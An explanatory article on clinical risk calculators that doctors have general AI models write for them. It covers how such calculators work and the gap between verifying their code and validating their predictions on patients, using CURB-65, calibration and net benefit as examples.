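# Clinical risk calculators written by AI models: validation and oversight

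## What is a clinical risk calculator, and how does an AI model write one?

A clinical risk calculator, or risk score, is a rule or equation that turns facts about a patient into a probability or risk category for a stated outcome within a stated time. Calculators are everyday tools for doctors, who use them to decide who needs a hospital bed or a scan and to tell patients what could go wrong in an operation. In *Use of mHealth Apps by General and Family Medicine Physicians in Portugal*, 111 of 120 family doctors who used health apps said they used them for calculators and clinical assessment tools.

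Making a calculator used to take patient data, a statistician and a programmer. Now a surgeon who is about to discuss an operation with a patient can describe the operation to a general model and ask for a web page that estimates the risk of a serious complication. A general model is an AI language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that its maker sells for any purpose and has not built as a medical product. Within minutes, it produces a page with boxes for age, weight and blood pressure, and a button that displays the risk as a percentage. This page is an ad hoc calculator, meaning one that a general model writes on request for one user or team, outside any product development process.

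*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors who build such tools themselves, lists a simple risk calculator for discussing consent to a procedure among the things clinicians might usefully make. One of the doctors' own tools, which counts the weeks between two eye injections, took less than fifteen minutes to build. Its maker could check the answers against a calendar, but a surgeon has no comparable way to check a complication risk.

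### The parts of a calculator

A clinical risk calculator takes facts about the patient as inputs, gives each a weight, and combines them into an output, either a score or a percentage. The output expresses the risk of an outcome, such as death, within a time horizon, such as 30 days. Most calculators also have a decision threshold, the output value at which the doctor changes the patient's care.

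CURB-65, a score for adults who arrive in hospital with pneumonia, has all of these parts and is simple enough to calculate by hand. The table applies it to an invented patient, using the criteria in the pneumonia guideline from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England.

| Input | Scores 1 point if | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Mental test score of 8 or less, or new disorientation | Alert | 0 |
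| Urea | Above 7 mmol/litre | 8.1 | 1 |
| Respiratory rate | 30 breaths a minute or more | 30 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | Systolic below 90, or diastolic 60 or less | 118/72 | 0 |
| Age | 65 or more | 72 | 1 |
| Total | | | 3 |

Three points put her in the high-risk band. NICE gives a mortality above 15% for this band and advises doctors to consider inpatient care, with referral to critical care if appropriate. With two points she would be in the intermediate band, where mortality is 3% to 15%, and her options would include a hospital-at-home service. Every weight is 1, which is crude but lets a doctor add up the score at the bedside. The score's developers pooled data on 1,068 hospital patients from the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands, 9% of whom died within 30 days. They built the score on four-fifths of these patients and tested it on the rest.

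Calculators that print a percentage mostly rest on logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights which best fit a set of patients with known outcomes. The calculator first adds up the weighted inputs:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here each x is an input, each b is its weight, and b₀ is a constant that sets the baseline. The sum can be any number, so a second step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

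p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Choi, Choi and Yoo (2025), in *Automated and code-free development of a risk calculator using ChatGPT-4*, published an equation of this kind that ChatGPT-4 had fitted to Korean survey data. It estimates the chance that a person with diabetes has retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina:

z = −3.167 − 0.020 × age − 0.043 × body mass index + 0.038 × years with diabetes + 0.682 (if on tablets) + 1.068 (if on insulin) + 0.015 × systolic blood pressure + 0.205 × HbA1c + 0.007 × fasting glucose − 0.074 × haemoglobin

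For example, a 60-year-old might have had diabetes for ten years and take tablets but not insulin, with a body mass index of 25, a systolic pressure of 130, an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 7.5%, glucose of 140 mg/dL and haemoglobin of 14 g/dL. For this patient, the sum is about −0.95 and the probability is 28%. If the same patient also takes insulin, the sum rises to 0.12 and the probability to 53%.

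The weak part of this calculator is its time horizon. Choi and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for a page showing a "DR risk score (%)" and a high-risk or low-risk label, but didn't specify what period the risk should cover. The survey examined each person once, so the equation can only estimate whether somebody has retinopathy now. A patient could easily read 28% as the chance of developing it later, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge can't be estimated from these data.

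### Three routes from a request to a web page

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for making software by describing it to an AI model. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) reserves the term for people who do not read the code the model writes. Ong and colleagues use it more broadly, for anything from relying completely on the model to collaborating with it responsibly, and describe three approaches.

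The most direct way to have an AI model write a calculator is to ask an ordinary chatbot for the code. The user copies the code into a separate editor, runs it, and returns to the chat when something breaks. Choi and colleagues used this method with ChatGPT. They uploaded a data file, listed 24 candidate variables, and asked for a logistic regression that would drop the ones that added little. They then asked for a web page, 800 by 800 pixels, with rounded text boxes and a frame to make it "look professional". ChatGPT wrote all the code, which they saved as a single file and opened in a browser.

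Integrated platforms such as Lovable and Replit put the conversation, the code editor and the running program in one browser window. They also build the parts that users don't see, such as a database, and can host the finished program. Ong and colleagues consider these platforms the easiest option for beginners, though users become dependent on the platform's owner. They are also the quickest way to turn an idea into a program that colleagues or patients can open from a link.

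With agentic coding tools, such as Claude Code and Devin, the user sets a goal and the AI system plans the steps, writes the code, runs it and revises it with little supervision. Ong and colleagues think experienced developers get the most from these tools, and warn that the user has a limited view of what the agent did.

Ong and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle of defining the tool, prompting, testing, debugging and documentation. The testing is software testing, which checks whether the page works, whether it gives error messages and whether it handles unusual entries. A clinician could repeat the cycle many times without comparing a prediction with what happened to a patient. Ong and colleagues place clinical risk calculators in the highest of their three risk tiers and ask for formal validation before anyone uses one, but that validation is not part of the cycle and takes far longer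 than fifteen minutes.

### How many of these tools exist

Nobody has counted the clinical risk calculators written by AI models. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call for a census of clinical vibe coding to replace what they describe as scattered case reports. The reports they list include teaching tools, a laser eye surgery calculator, and a platform for analysing protein data that one researcher built with four prompts in under ten minutes for less than two dollars. Published cases are probably a small share of the total and better than the typical one, since a clinician who makes a calculator for one clinic has little reason to write a paper about it.

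Surveys of doctors do not supply the missing information. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians, and 81% reported using AI in their practice or being aware of its use there. The survey listed 17 uses, and making software is not among those in its published results. Among physicians who thought AI prediction of health risks and treatment outcomes relevant to their work, about four in ten already used it or expected to within the year, which suggests some demand. Professional bodies have also begun to teach the method. For example, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine has a session called *The Future Is Prompted* on building healthcare apps by prompting.

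There is even less evidence about patients. Robert Pearl, a physician who writes for Forbes, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It is unknown how many of them get a calculator, or just a percentage.

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi also found no incident traced to a vibe-coded clinical tool, either in the academic literature or in the US regulator's database of device problems. They attribute this to how new the practice is. Without a count of the tools in use, the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

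### Verification and validation

In *Abridge’s Dr. Michal Nedoszytko on Physicians Who Build Software*, an episode of the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist who has built software for two decades, firmly distinguishes making software from making it safe. A risk calculator's safety depends on two separate checks. Verification checks that the software computes the formula its maker intended. Validation checks that the formula's predictions are accurate for patients whose outcomes are already known.

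The 72-year-old with pneumonia shows how verification can fail. She breathes exactly 30 times a minute, which earns a point under NICE's criteria. In Bugs and Drugs' *CURB-65*, a table for prescribers, the criterion is "> 30", so she scores 2 instead of 3 and drops into the intermediate band. This is under-triage, placing a patient in a lower risk category than the true one. A Canadian handout, CFPC's *CURB-65 Pneumonia Predictive Tool* (2012), has the breathing rate right but gives a point for a systolic pressure of exactly 90, where NICE requires a pressure below 90. People made both tables. A program that copied either one would run without an error message, and testing it with patients breathing 20 and 35 times a minute would not reveal the mistake, which appears only at the exact cut-off.

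Software can also accurately reproduce a doubtful published number. Bugs and Drugs gives a 57% risk of death for a score of 5, a figure that comes from the score's developers. Only seven patients in the group they used to build the score had 5 points. One died, and three others survived after mechanical ventilation. Four out of seven is 57%, which suggests that the figure includes ventilated survivors as well as deaths.

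An older pneumonia rule from the British Thoracic Society, a forerunner of CURB-65, passes verification easily but does much worse on validation. It uses only urea, breathing rate and blood pressure, so it is simple to code correctly. The systematic review *Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that the rule flagged 87.5% of the patients who died among the 511 its developers used to build it. When other researchers tested the same formula on 245 new patients, it flagged 70% of those who died.

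The validation gap is the difference between a calculator that runs and looks right and one whose predictions have been shown to hold for the patients it is used on. Even the code may be wrong when a program runs without errors. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested 450 AI-written programs for construction safety and describes "silent failures", in which a program runs without errors but gets the safety calculations wrong. The study used small models that are now old, so it is better evidence of what kind of error occurs than of how often it occurs today.

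Choi and colleagues report that the Korean calculator's page worked without errors on computers and phones. They also tested its equations on people surveyed in a later year, which most ad hoc calculators will never undergo. But the page also estimates the risk of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and the later survey included only three people who had it. The equation identified all three, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. The table of weights also has a verification problem, because it gives the white blood cell count in cells per microlitre, though the weight of 0.200 makes sense only for a count in thousands. A user who followed the label and typed 7,000 instead of 7 would add 1,400 to the sum and get a risk of 100%.

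### Four kinds of AI-written calculator

How much evidence supports an AI-written calculator depends on how the model produced it. A model can produce one in four ways, and the finished pages can look identical. The surgeon who asked for a complication risk without naming a score or supplying any data may not know which way the model used.

The model may have coded a published score, such as CURB-65. If the page computes CURB-65 correctly, all the research on the score, including on its weaknesses, applies to the page for patients like those in the studies. Someone still has to check that the computation is correct. Research on medical calculation by AI has concentrated on published scores. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026), for instance, presents a method that relies on predefined calculators and may not work for formulas absent from its training data.

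A model can also alter a published score or combine several, often because the user asked for something more convenient. The new total then has no evidence behind it, even though its parts do. For example, CRB-65 is CURB-65 without the urea test, and family doctors use it when they have no blood result. NICE rates one point on CURB-65 as low risk (under 3%) but one point on CRB-65 as intermediate risk (1% to 10%). If a model deleted the urea box but kept the old bands, the calculator would label some intermediate-risk patients as low risk. A chatbot can write a changed score in a minute without any patient data, whereas researchers who change a score test the new version on patients. *Expanded CURB-65* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2016) added three blood tests to the original five items, compared the result with existing scores on 1,640 patients in China, and then tested it on another 1,164 in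 Italy.

An AI model can also write a new score. If it devises one from memory, it picks factors that medical writing links to the outcome and gives them plausible weights. At best, there is evidence that each factor matters. That evidence does not establish how many points each factor should get or what risk a total of 6 represents, and the score as a whole isn't based on data from any group of patients.

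A new score fitted to the user's own data is based on real patients, but its quality depends on that dataset and the analysis. Jun, Ryu and Yoo (2025), in *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model*, gave ChatGPT-4 records of 1,268 eyes after laser surgery and split them three to one between building the formula and testing it. Choi and colleagues had much less data for macular oedema, with 24 candidate variables but only 37 cases, fewer than 30 of them in the part of the dataset used for fitting. The developers of CURB-65 had planned for at least ten deaths per variable, because with fewer a formula tends to fit chance patterns in its own data. Choi and colleagues add that ChatGPT-4 often made arbitrary choices where the prompt left something unspecified, so a user may not know which analytical choices went into the weights.

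Finally, the model may simply state a probability, with no explicit formula. A patient types in symptoms and test results and reads "about 12%". Verification is impossible because there is no intended formula to compare the answer with. The answer may also be unstable, since Choi and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 did not always reply consistently to the same question. Validation remains possible in principle, because researchers could give the model the records of several thousand past patients and compare its percentages with what happened. The result would apply only to that version of the model and that wording of the question.

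## What shows that a risk calculator works?

A risk calculator works if its predictions match what happens to patients and if care improves when doctors act on them. To show this, researchers define the outcome and the patients, collect enough data and fit the formula. They test it on the data they collected (internal validation) and then on patients from another place or time (external validation). They correct it where its predicted risks are inaccurate, then check whether using it improves care.

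### Defining the outcome and the patients

Before the "serious complication" in the surgeon's request can serve as an outcome, somebody has to decide which events count, who records them, and how long after the operation they count. They also have to define the patients, including which operation they had, in what kind of hospital, and whom the calculator leaves out.

A risk calculator can only use information that doctors have when they make the prediction. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a calculator that doctors use before surgery to estimate the risk of death within 28 days. It can't use blood loss during the operation, although that might predict death well in old records, because nobody knows it when the patient is deciding whether to consent.

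### Fitting the formula

In the derivation step, researchers choose the inputs and calculate their weights from patients with known outcomes. The main hazard is overfitting, in which the formula picks up chance patterns in those patients along with the real ones. The chance patterns don't recur in new patients, so the formula does worse on them.

Researchers often use the AUROC to measure discrimination, which is how well a calculator ranks patients by risk. The AUROC is the probability that the calculator gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

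Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated overfitting with the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. Their formula used four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten that were unrelated to death. When fitted to all the patients, it had an AUROC of 0.815. They then refitted it repeatedly to smaller samples, starting at 200 patients, and scored each version on the same patients used to fit it. In the small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average.

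A larger sample reduces overfitting. How large it must be depends partly on how many weights the formula has to estimate. The developers of CURB-65 relied on a rule of ten deaths per variable. In 2019 Riley and other statisticians published a more exact method, which *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* uses as its benchmark. The sample has to be large enough to limit overfitting of the weights, to limit the optimism in how well the formula seems to fit, and to estimate the overall risk precisely. Researchers calculate a number for each requirement and take the largest. For the first, the calculation is:

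n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

P is the number of weights, R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the formula explains, and S is 0.9 if researchers will tolerate weights about 10% too extreme. *Development and validation of a prognostic score for TIPS placement*, a study of a procedure for patients with cirrhosis, assumed seven weights, an R² of 0.1 and a death rate of 13% within a year. Those values give a sample size of 595 patients, of whom about 78 would die within a year. The researchers enrolled 925.

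They counted only the seven weights in their final formula, but the method requires counting every candidate variable. Even a variable that was tried and dropped could have matched a chance pattern in the data. With the Korean calculator's 24 candidates and the other assumptions unchanged, the minimum rises to 2,038 patients.

### Internal validation

The simplest way to check for overfitting is to hold some patients back and test the formula on them, as Jun and colleagues and the developers of CURB-65 did. Collins and colleagues generally advise against this. A random split leaves fewer patients for fitting and often too few for a useful test. If the deaths in the CURB-65 data were evenly spread, the test group included about 19 deaths. Researchers who dislike the result can also split the data again until they get a better one, which is easy to do with a chatbot.

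Bootstrapping uses all the patients for both purposes:

1. Fit the formula to all the patients and record its AUROC on them.
2. Draw patients at random to make a new sample of the same size, putting each one back after the draw. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole fitting process on the new sample, including the choice of variables.
4. Measure the new formula's AUROC on the new sample and on the original patients. The difference is the optimism.
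5. Do this about 500 times, average the optimism, and subtract it from the AUROC in the first step.

If the original AUROC was 0.85 and the average optimism was 0.06, the corrected figure is 0.79. Cross-validation usually gives a similar estimate. Researchers divide the patients into five or ten groups, fit the formula on all but one, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until they have left out each group once.

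Both methods depend on repeating every decision that shaped the formula. If a chatbot did the analysis and the user can't list its arbitrary choices, the user can't repeat them 500 times, and the correction will probably be too small.

With data from several hospitals or regions, researchers can leave out one place at a time, develop the formula on the rest, and test it on the place left out. This gives them a little evidence of how well the formula works in new places. The developers of ISARIC 4C, a calculator for deterioration in patients with covid-19, did this with 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. Collins and colleagues report that the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region.

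### External validation

In external validation, researchers apply the unchanged formula to patients from a different place or time and compare its predictions with the outcomes. The patients should resemble those on whom doctors will use it. Riley and colleagues point out that UK Biobank, a popular research database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data does not show how well a calculator performs in anyone older.

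Ranking is only part of the test. A calculator also needs good calibration, which is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of patients given a risk of 10%, about 10% should have the outcome. Researchers plot observed against predicted risk as a curve and summarise it with two numbers. For a logistic formula, they take each patient's z, the weighted sum that the formula turns into a probability, and fit a new equation to the outcomes:

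log odds of the outcome = a + b × z

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1, a common result of overfitting, means that predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. To get the calibration intercept, also called calibration-in-the-large, researchers fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative value means that the calculator overestimates risk on average. A simpler measure is the observed/expected ratio, the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number predicted.

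None of these figures is enough on its own. Riley and colleagues took a formula for death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients from a large trial, and tested it on 38,642 others from the same trial. The AUROC of 0.81 and the observed/expected ratio of 1.01 look reassuring, but the calibration slope was only 0.72 because the formula overestimated high risks. Where it predicted more than 30%, the actual risk was between 5 and 30 percentage points lower. This hardly matters to a doctor who changes treatment at a risk of 5% to 10%, because predictions in that range were accurate. But the formula would give the family of a very sick patient a misleading estimate of the risk of death.

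Measuring calibration takes many patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a covid-19 calculator that was perfectly calibrated by design. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the studies. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. A sample size calculation tailored to this calculator gave 949 patients, 408 of them with the outcome, compared with 347 patients for measuring the AUROC alone.

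Most people who make an ad hoc calculator cannot reach these numbers. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year, with a serious complication in 5% of them, would need ten years to see 100 complications.

### Net benefit

AUROC and calibration describe the predictions, but a doctor also needs to know whether acting on them does more good than harm. That depends on the risk threshold, the predicted risk at which the doctor would treat. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains how to derive the threshold from a treatment's effects. Suppose a drug prevents one in ten heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. For a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. The benefit and harm are equal,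 so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented two in ten heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

A threshold of 10% also implies a rate of exchange. A doctor who treats at 10% accepts nine needless treatments for each patient who would have had the outcome, so a needless treatment counts for one ninth of a useful one. Net benefit uses this rate to combine the two kinds of result:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

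Here n is the number of patients and p is the threshold. TP (true positives) is the number of treated patients who would have had the outcome, and FP (false positives) is the number who wouldn't. At a threshold of 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9.

The AUROC doesn't detect errors that change the predicted risks but keep the patients in the same order. For example, a calibrated calculator might flag 300 of 1,000 patients as having a risk of 10% or more. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 will have the outcome, including 70 of those flagged. If a copy of the calculator has an error that doubles every predicted risk, and no original prediction was above 50%, the AUROC stays the same. But the copy flags 600 patients, because everyone whose predicted risk was 5% or more is now at 10% or more.

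| Strategy | Treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated calculator | 300 | 70 | 230 | 0.070 − 0.230/9 = 0.044 |
| Copy with doubled risks | 600 | 90 | 510 | 0.090 − 0.510/9 = 0.033 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. The calibrated calculator does as much good as finding 44 patients with the outcome among the 1,000 and treating nobody needlessly, and the copy does as much good as finding 33. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* notes that net benefit can't exceed the share of patients who have the outcome, so a perfect calculator would score 0.100. The copy finds 20 more patients than the calibrated calculator, but it also treats another 280 who didn't need it. A 10% threshold accepts nine needless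 treatments for each extra patient found, so 20 extra patients would justify only 180. In effect, the copy's error has lowered the doctor's threshold from 10% to 5% without the doctor knowing.

Underestimating risk can be worse than overestimating it. Vickers and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer calculator that divides every risk by ten. Its AUROC is unchanged, but a man whose risk is 40% sees 4% and decides against a biopsy. They also cite a real prostate calculator that underestimated risk so much that doctors would have done better to offer every man in the study a biopsy than to use it.

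Whether a calculator is useful depends on the risk threshold for treatment. Researchers should therefore settle the reasonable range of thresholds with doctors and patients before they look at the results, rather than pick the threshold at which the calculator looks best. In a breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, the calculator was better than treating everyone only at thresholds of 38% or higher.

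### Why performance changes between hospitals and over time

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's good result in one place is weak evidence that it will work in another, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

Different kinds of hospital see different patients, and this can affect a calculator's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. Discrimination tends to be lower where patients are more alike. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every calculator in the study discriminated better at the cancer centres.

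Calibration can vary much more between groups of patients. When researchers tested a calculator for death from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, there were on average 65 deaths for every 100 it predicted. They estimated that in a new group the figure could be from 23 to 189. The same calculator could therefore overstate the risk fourfold in one hospital and understate it by almost half in another.

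Measurements also vary, even when the input has the same name. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, depends partly on whether the doctor thinks another diagnosis is less likely than a clot, and doctors often disagree about the same patient. Some of the variation is hard to see in the data. An AI system for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78, but when researchers compared patients who were similar in age, symptoms, type of scanner and urgency of the request, the AUROC fell to 0.52, barely above chance.

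EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is the clearest example of a calculator's accuracy changing over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Surgeons were operating on patients with higher predicted risk, while surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC, which measures how well the calculator ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

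Using a calculator can make its predictions seem less accurate. If doctors use it to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, fewer of those patients have the outcome, and the calculator then seems to overestimate risk. Nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without the treatment.

### Recalibration

Researchers can often repair poor calibration without building a new calculator. The simplest repair changes only the constant, b₀, so that the average prediction matches the average outcome. By a rough calculation, EuroSCORE's constant would need to be lowered by about 1 in the last year of that study, which would change a predicted risk of 20% to about 8%. If the slope is also wrong, researchers can multiply all the weights by the same number. Neither repair changes how the calculator ranks patients, as long as that number is positive, so a calculator that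 ranks them badly will still do so.

Recalibration requires data on recent local patients with known outcomes, which an ad hoc calculator usually lacks. A general model can change the constant on request, but it can't work out the right value without those data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local validation study before a hospital uses a calculator, followed by monitoring and further updates.

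### Effect on patients

A calculator can predict well without changing how patients are treated, because doctors may ignore it or already know what it predicts. Net benefit is calculated as if doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above the threshold and nobody below it, but they may not do so.

An impact study tests how using a calculator affects patients, ideally by randomly assigning patients or clinics to care with or without it and comparing their health afterwards. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models*, a review of calculators for a lung disease of premature babies, recommends external validation and then an impact study before doctors adopt one, with net benefit used first to screen out weak candidates. The strictest standard in *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of calculators for an infection in dialysis patients, also requires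 a demonstrated effect on patient outcomes. That is probably more than a low-stakes tool needs, but I think that, in principle, prediction alone shouldn't be enough for a calculator that decides who gets treatment.

### What the word "validated" can mean

Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, quote a definition of validation as establishing that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to develop it. A calculator can meet that definition, but Van Calster and colleagues think no calculator is ever validated. One external validation covers one population at one time, and even good results in dozens of places would not guarantee good results in the next. They also reject the common practice of calling a calculator validated because its AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, cut-offs that have no scientific basis.

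Doctors still have to choose a calculator, and even if none can fully meet this standard, some have better evidence than others. Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistent results across many settings, with recent data, would be important and reassuring, but they object to treating the question as settled. Collins and colleagues add that people can mistake "validated" for approval, when a calculator may have done badly in its validation study. They are also less insistent on early external validation, which they think may be unnecessary if the original data were large and representative and the internal validation was sound.

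The word "validated" is informative only alongside details of which patients the calculator was tested in, where and when, how many of them had the outcome, and how good the calibration was. The phrase "based on a validated score" on a web page may be accurate even if researchers tested the score twenty years ago in another country.

### What the reporting and appraisal guidelines ask for

Two guidelines list most of these requirements. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether they use regression or machine learning. It is a reporting checklist and doesn't measure quality, so a researcher could complete every item for a poor calculator.

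*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 16 questions for judging how well researchers developed a calculator and 18 for judging the risk of bias in how they tested it, meaning the risk that the reported performance is systematically wrong. The questions cover the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis, including whether the sample was large enough, whether the researchers dealt with overfitting, and whether information from the test data leaked into the fitting.

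The table shows how some of the main TRIPOD+AI items apply to a score that a general model devised from memory, such as the surgeon's complication calculator.

| What TRIPOD+AI asks for | What the maker of the calculator can answer |
|---|---|
| Intended patients and users | Can state them |
| Outcome and time horizon | Can state them, but nobody has measured the outcome |
| Source and dates of the patient data | No data |
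| Number of patients and outcomes, with a justification | No data |
| How the inputs were chosen and the formula built | Only the AI model's own explanation |
| Full formula or code | Available |
| Performance, with confidence intervals | No results |
| What to do about missing or poor-quality inputs | Can decide and state it |

The maker can answer the items about purpose and code, which are enough for verification. The items that bear on validation stay blank because they need data from patients. Similarly, an assessor using PROBAST+AI can answer its question about whether the inputs are available when the doctor needs them, but not its 18 questions about testing, because no test took place.

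Users can answer more of the items for other AI-written calculators. If the model correctly coded a published score, the user can find whatever answers were reported in the studies of that score. If it fitted a formula to the user's own data, the user can answer most of the items by keeping the data, the prompts and the analysis code.

A third guideline, TRIPOD-LLM (2025), has 19 main items. According to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, it applies to studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a large language model. It therefore suits a study of a chatbot that states a patient's risk directly, where the model version and prompt wording affect the answer. TRIPOD+AI is a closer fit when a chatbot has only written the calculator's code, because the formula then makes the predictions. A study of how well chatbots write calculators would need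 both guidelines.

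## How often do published calculators meet that standard?

Most published calculators do not meet that standard. Their developers had patient data and published in medical journals, but many of the studies were too small, left out calibration, or never tested the formula on patients from elsewhere. A fair comparison would be between an AI-written calculator and these ordinary ones, because doctors rarely have an ideal calculator to use instead.

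### The covid-19 models

The covid-19 pandemic produced hundreds of new calculators in about a year. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) tried to appraise all of them in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they updated four times over two years. The final version covers 731 models or validations from papers published by February 2021. Tests for the virus were widely available by the last update, so the reviewers focused on the 606 entries about prognosis rather than diagnosis. Of these, 381 were new models and 225 were external validations of existing ones.

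The reviewers applied PROBAST, the forerunner of PROBAST+AI, and rated 545 of the 606 entries (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only seven of the new models were rated low risk. The other 22 low-risk entries came from one study, which tested existing models on 411 patients at a single UK centre.

Wynants and colleagues identified eight models with adequate performance. Four estimate risk in the general population, one is for emergency departments, and three, including the ISARIC 4C deterioration model, are for patients already in hospital. The reviewers wanted even these eight validated further before doctors used them.

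The most common fault was a small sample, which affected 67% of the entries. Half of the new models used data from 414 patients or fewer. About 41% of the entries did not properly allow for overfitting, and only 26% included a calibration plot. Among the models for patients who already had covid-19, 65% did not specify a time horizon, the same omission as in the Korean retinopathy calculator. A quarter of all the entries had sound data and a sound design and failed only on the statistical analysis, a problem that could have been avoided without recruiting more patients.

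A high risk of bias means that a model's reported accuracy is probably too high, though the model may still predict well. The UK study gives some idea of the size of the overestimate. Many of the covid-19 papers reported an AUROC above 0.8, but no model in the UK study exceeded 0.78. CURB-65, which predates the pandemic, had an AUROC of 0.75 and ranked patients better than six of the study's seven new models for predicting death. The comparison is rough because the models used different time horizons and the margins of error overlap.

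### Other medical fields

Reviews of other fields suggest that the covid-19 models were not much worse than usual, even though researchers worked under extreme time pressure in 2020.

In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) screened a random sample of articles from 1995 to 2020 and found 109 that built a prediction model by regression. They estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles presenting new models of all kinds by 2024. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) looked at 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use.

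Three reviews from 2026 focus on AI and machine learning. *Before Sepsis Strikes* covers predicting sepsis after major abdominal surgery, and *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* covers finding people with raised blood sugar. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* covers resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. It appraises 80 studies in full and compares types of model, including regression and tree ensembles, which combine the results of many decision trees.

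| Review | What it counted | External validation | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arshi and colleagues | 109 articles, all fields | 13% | 28% |
| Saelmans and colleagues | 56 models in clinical use | 27% | 32% |
| *Before Sepsis Strikes* | 45 studies | 33% | 20% |
| *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* | 26 studies | 4% | A minority |
| *Validation, Calibration and Transparency* | Regression studies | 48% | 52% |
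| *Validation, Calibration and Transparency* | Tree ensemble studies | 48% | 23% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Arshi and colleagues, for example, counted only validation in the article that introduced the model, which excludes any later tests by other teams. Such tests are not common, however. They cite a study of 127 models in which the probability of external validation within five years was 16%.

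External validations often omit calibration too. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* found that 90% of 1,417 validation analyses did not report it. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found that eight of ten recent reviews in that field also did not mention calibration.

When researchers do test a model elsewhere, the results vary. The AUROC of one sepsis model in *Before Sepsis Strikes* fell from 0.78 to 0.60, while another's barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. Nobody could have predicted from the original results which model would perform about as well elsewhere.

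Some fields do better. *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease* rated 10 of 15 models for individual patients at low risk of bias. In *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use*, 22 of 35 performance estimates came with some measure of calibration, though only five had external validation, calibration and an analysis of net benefit.

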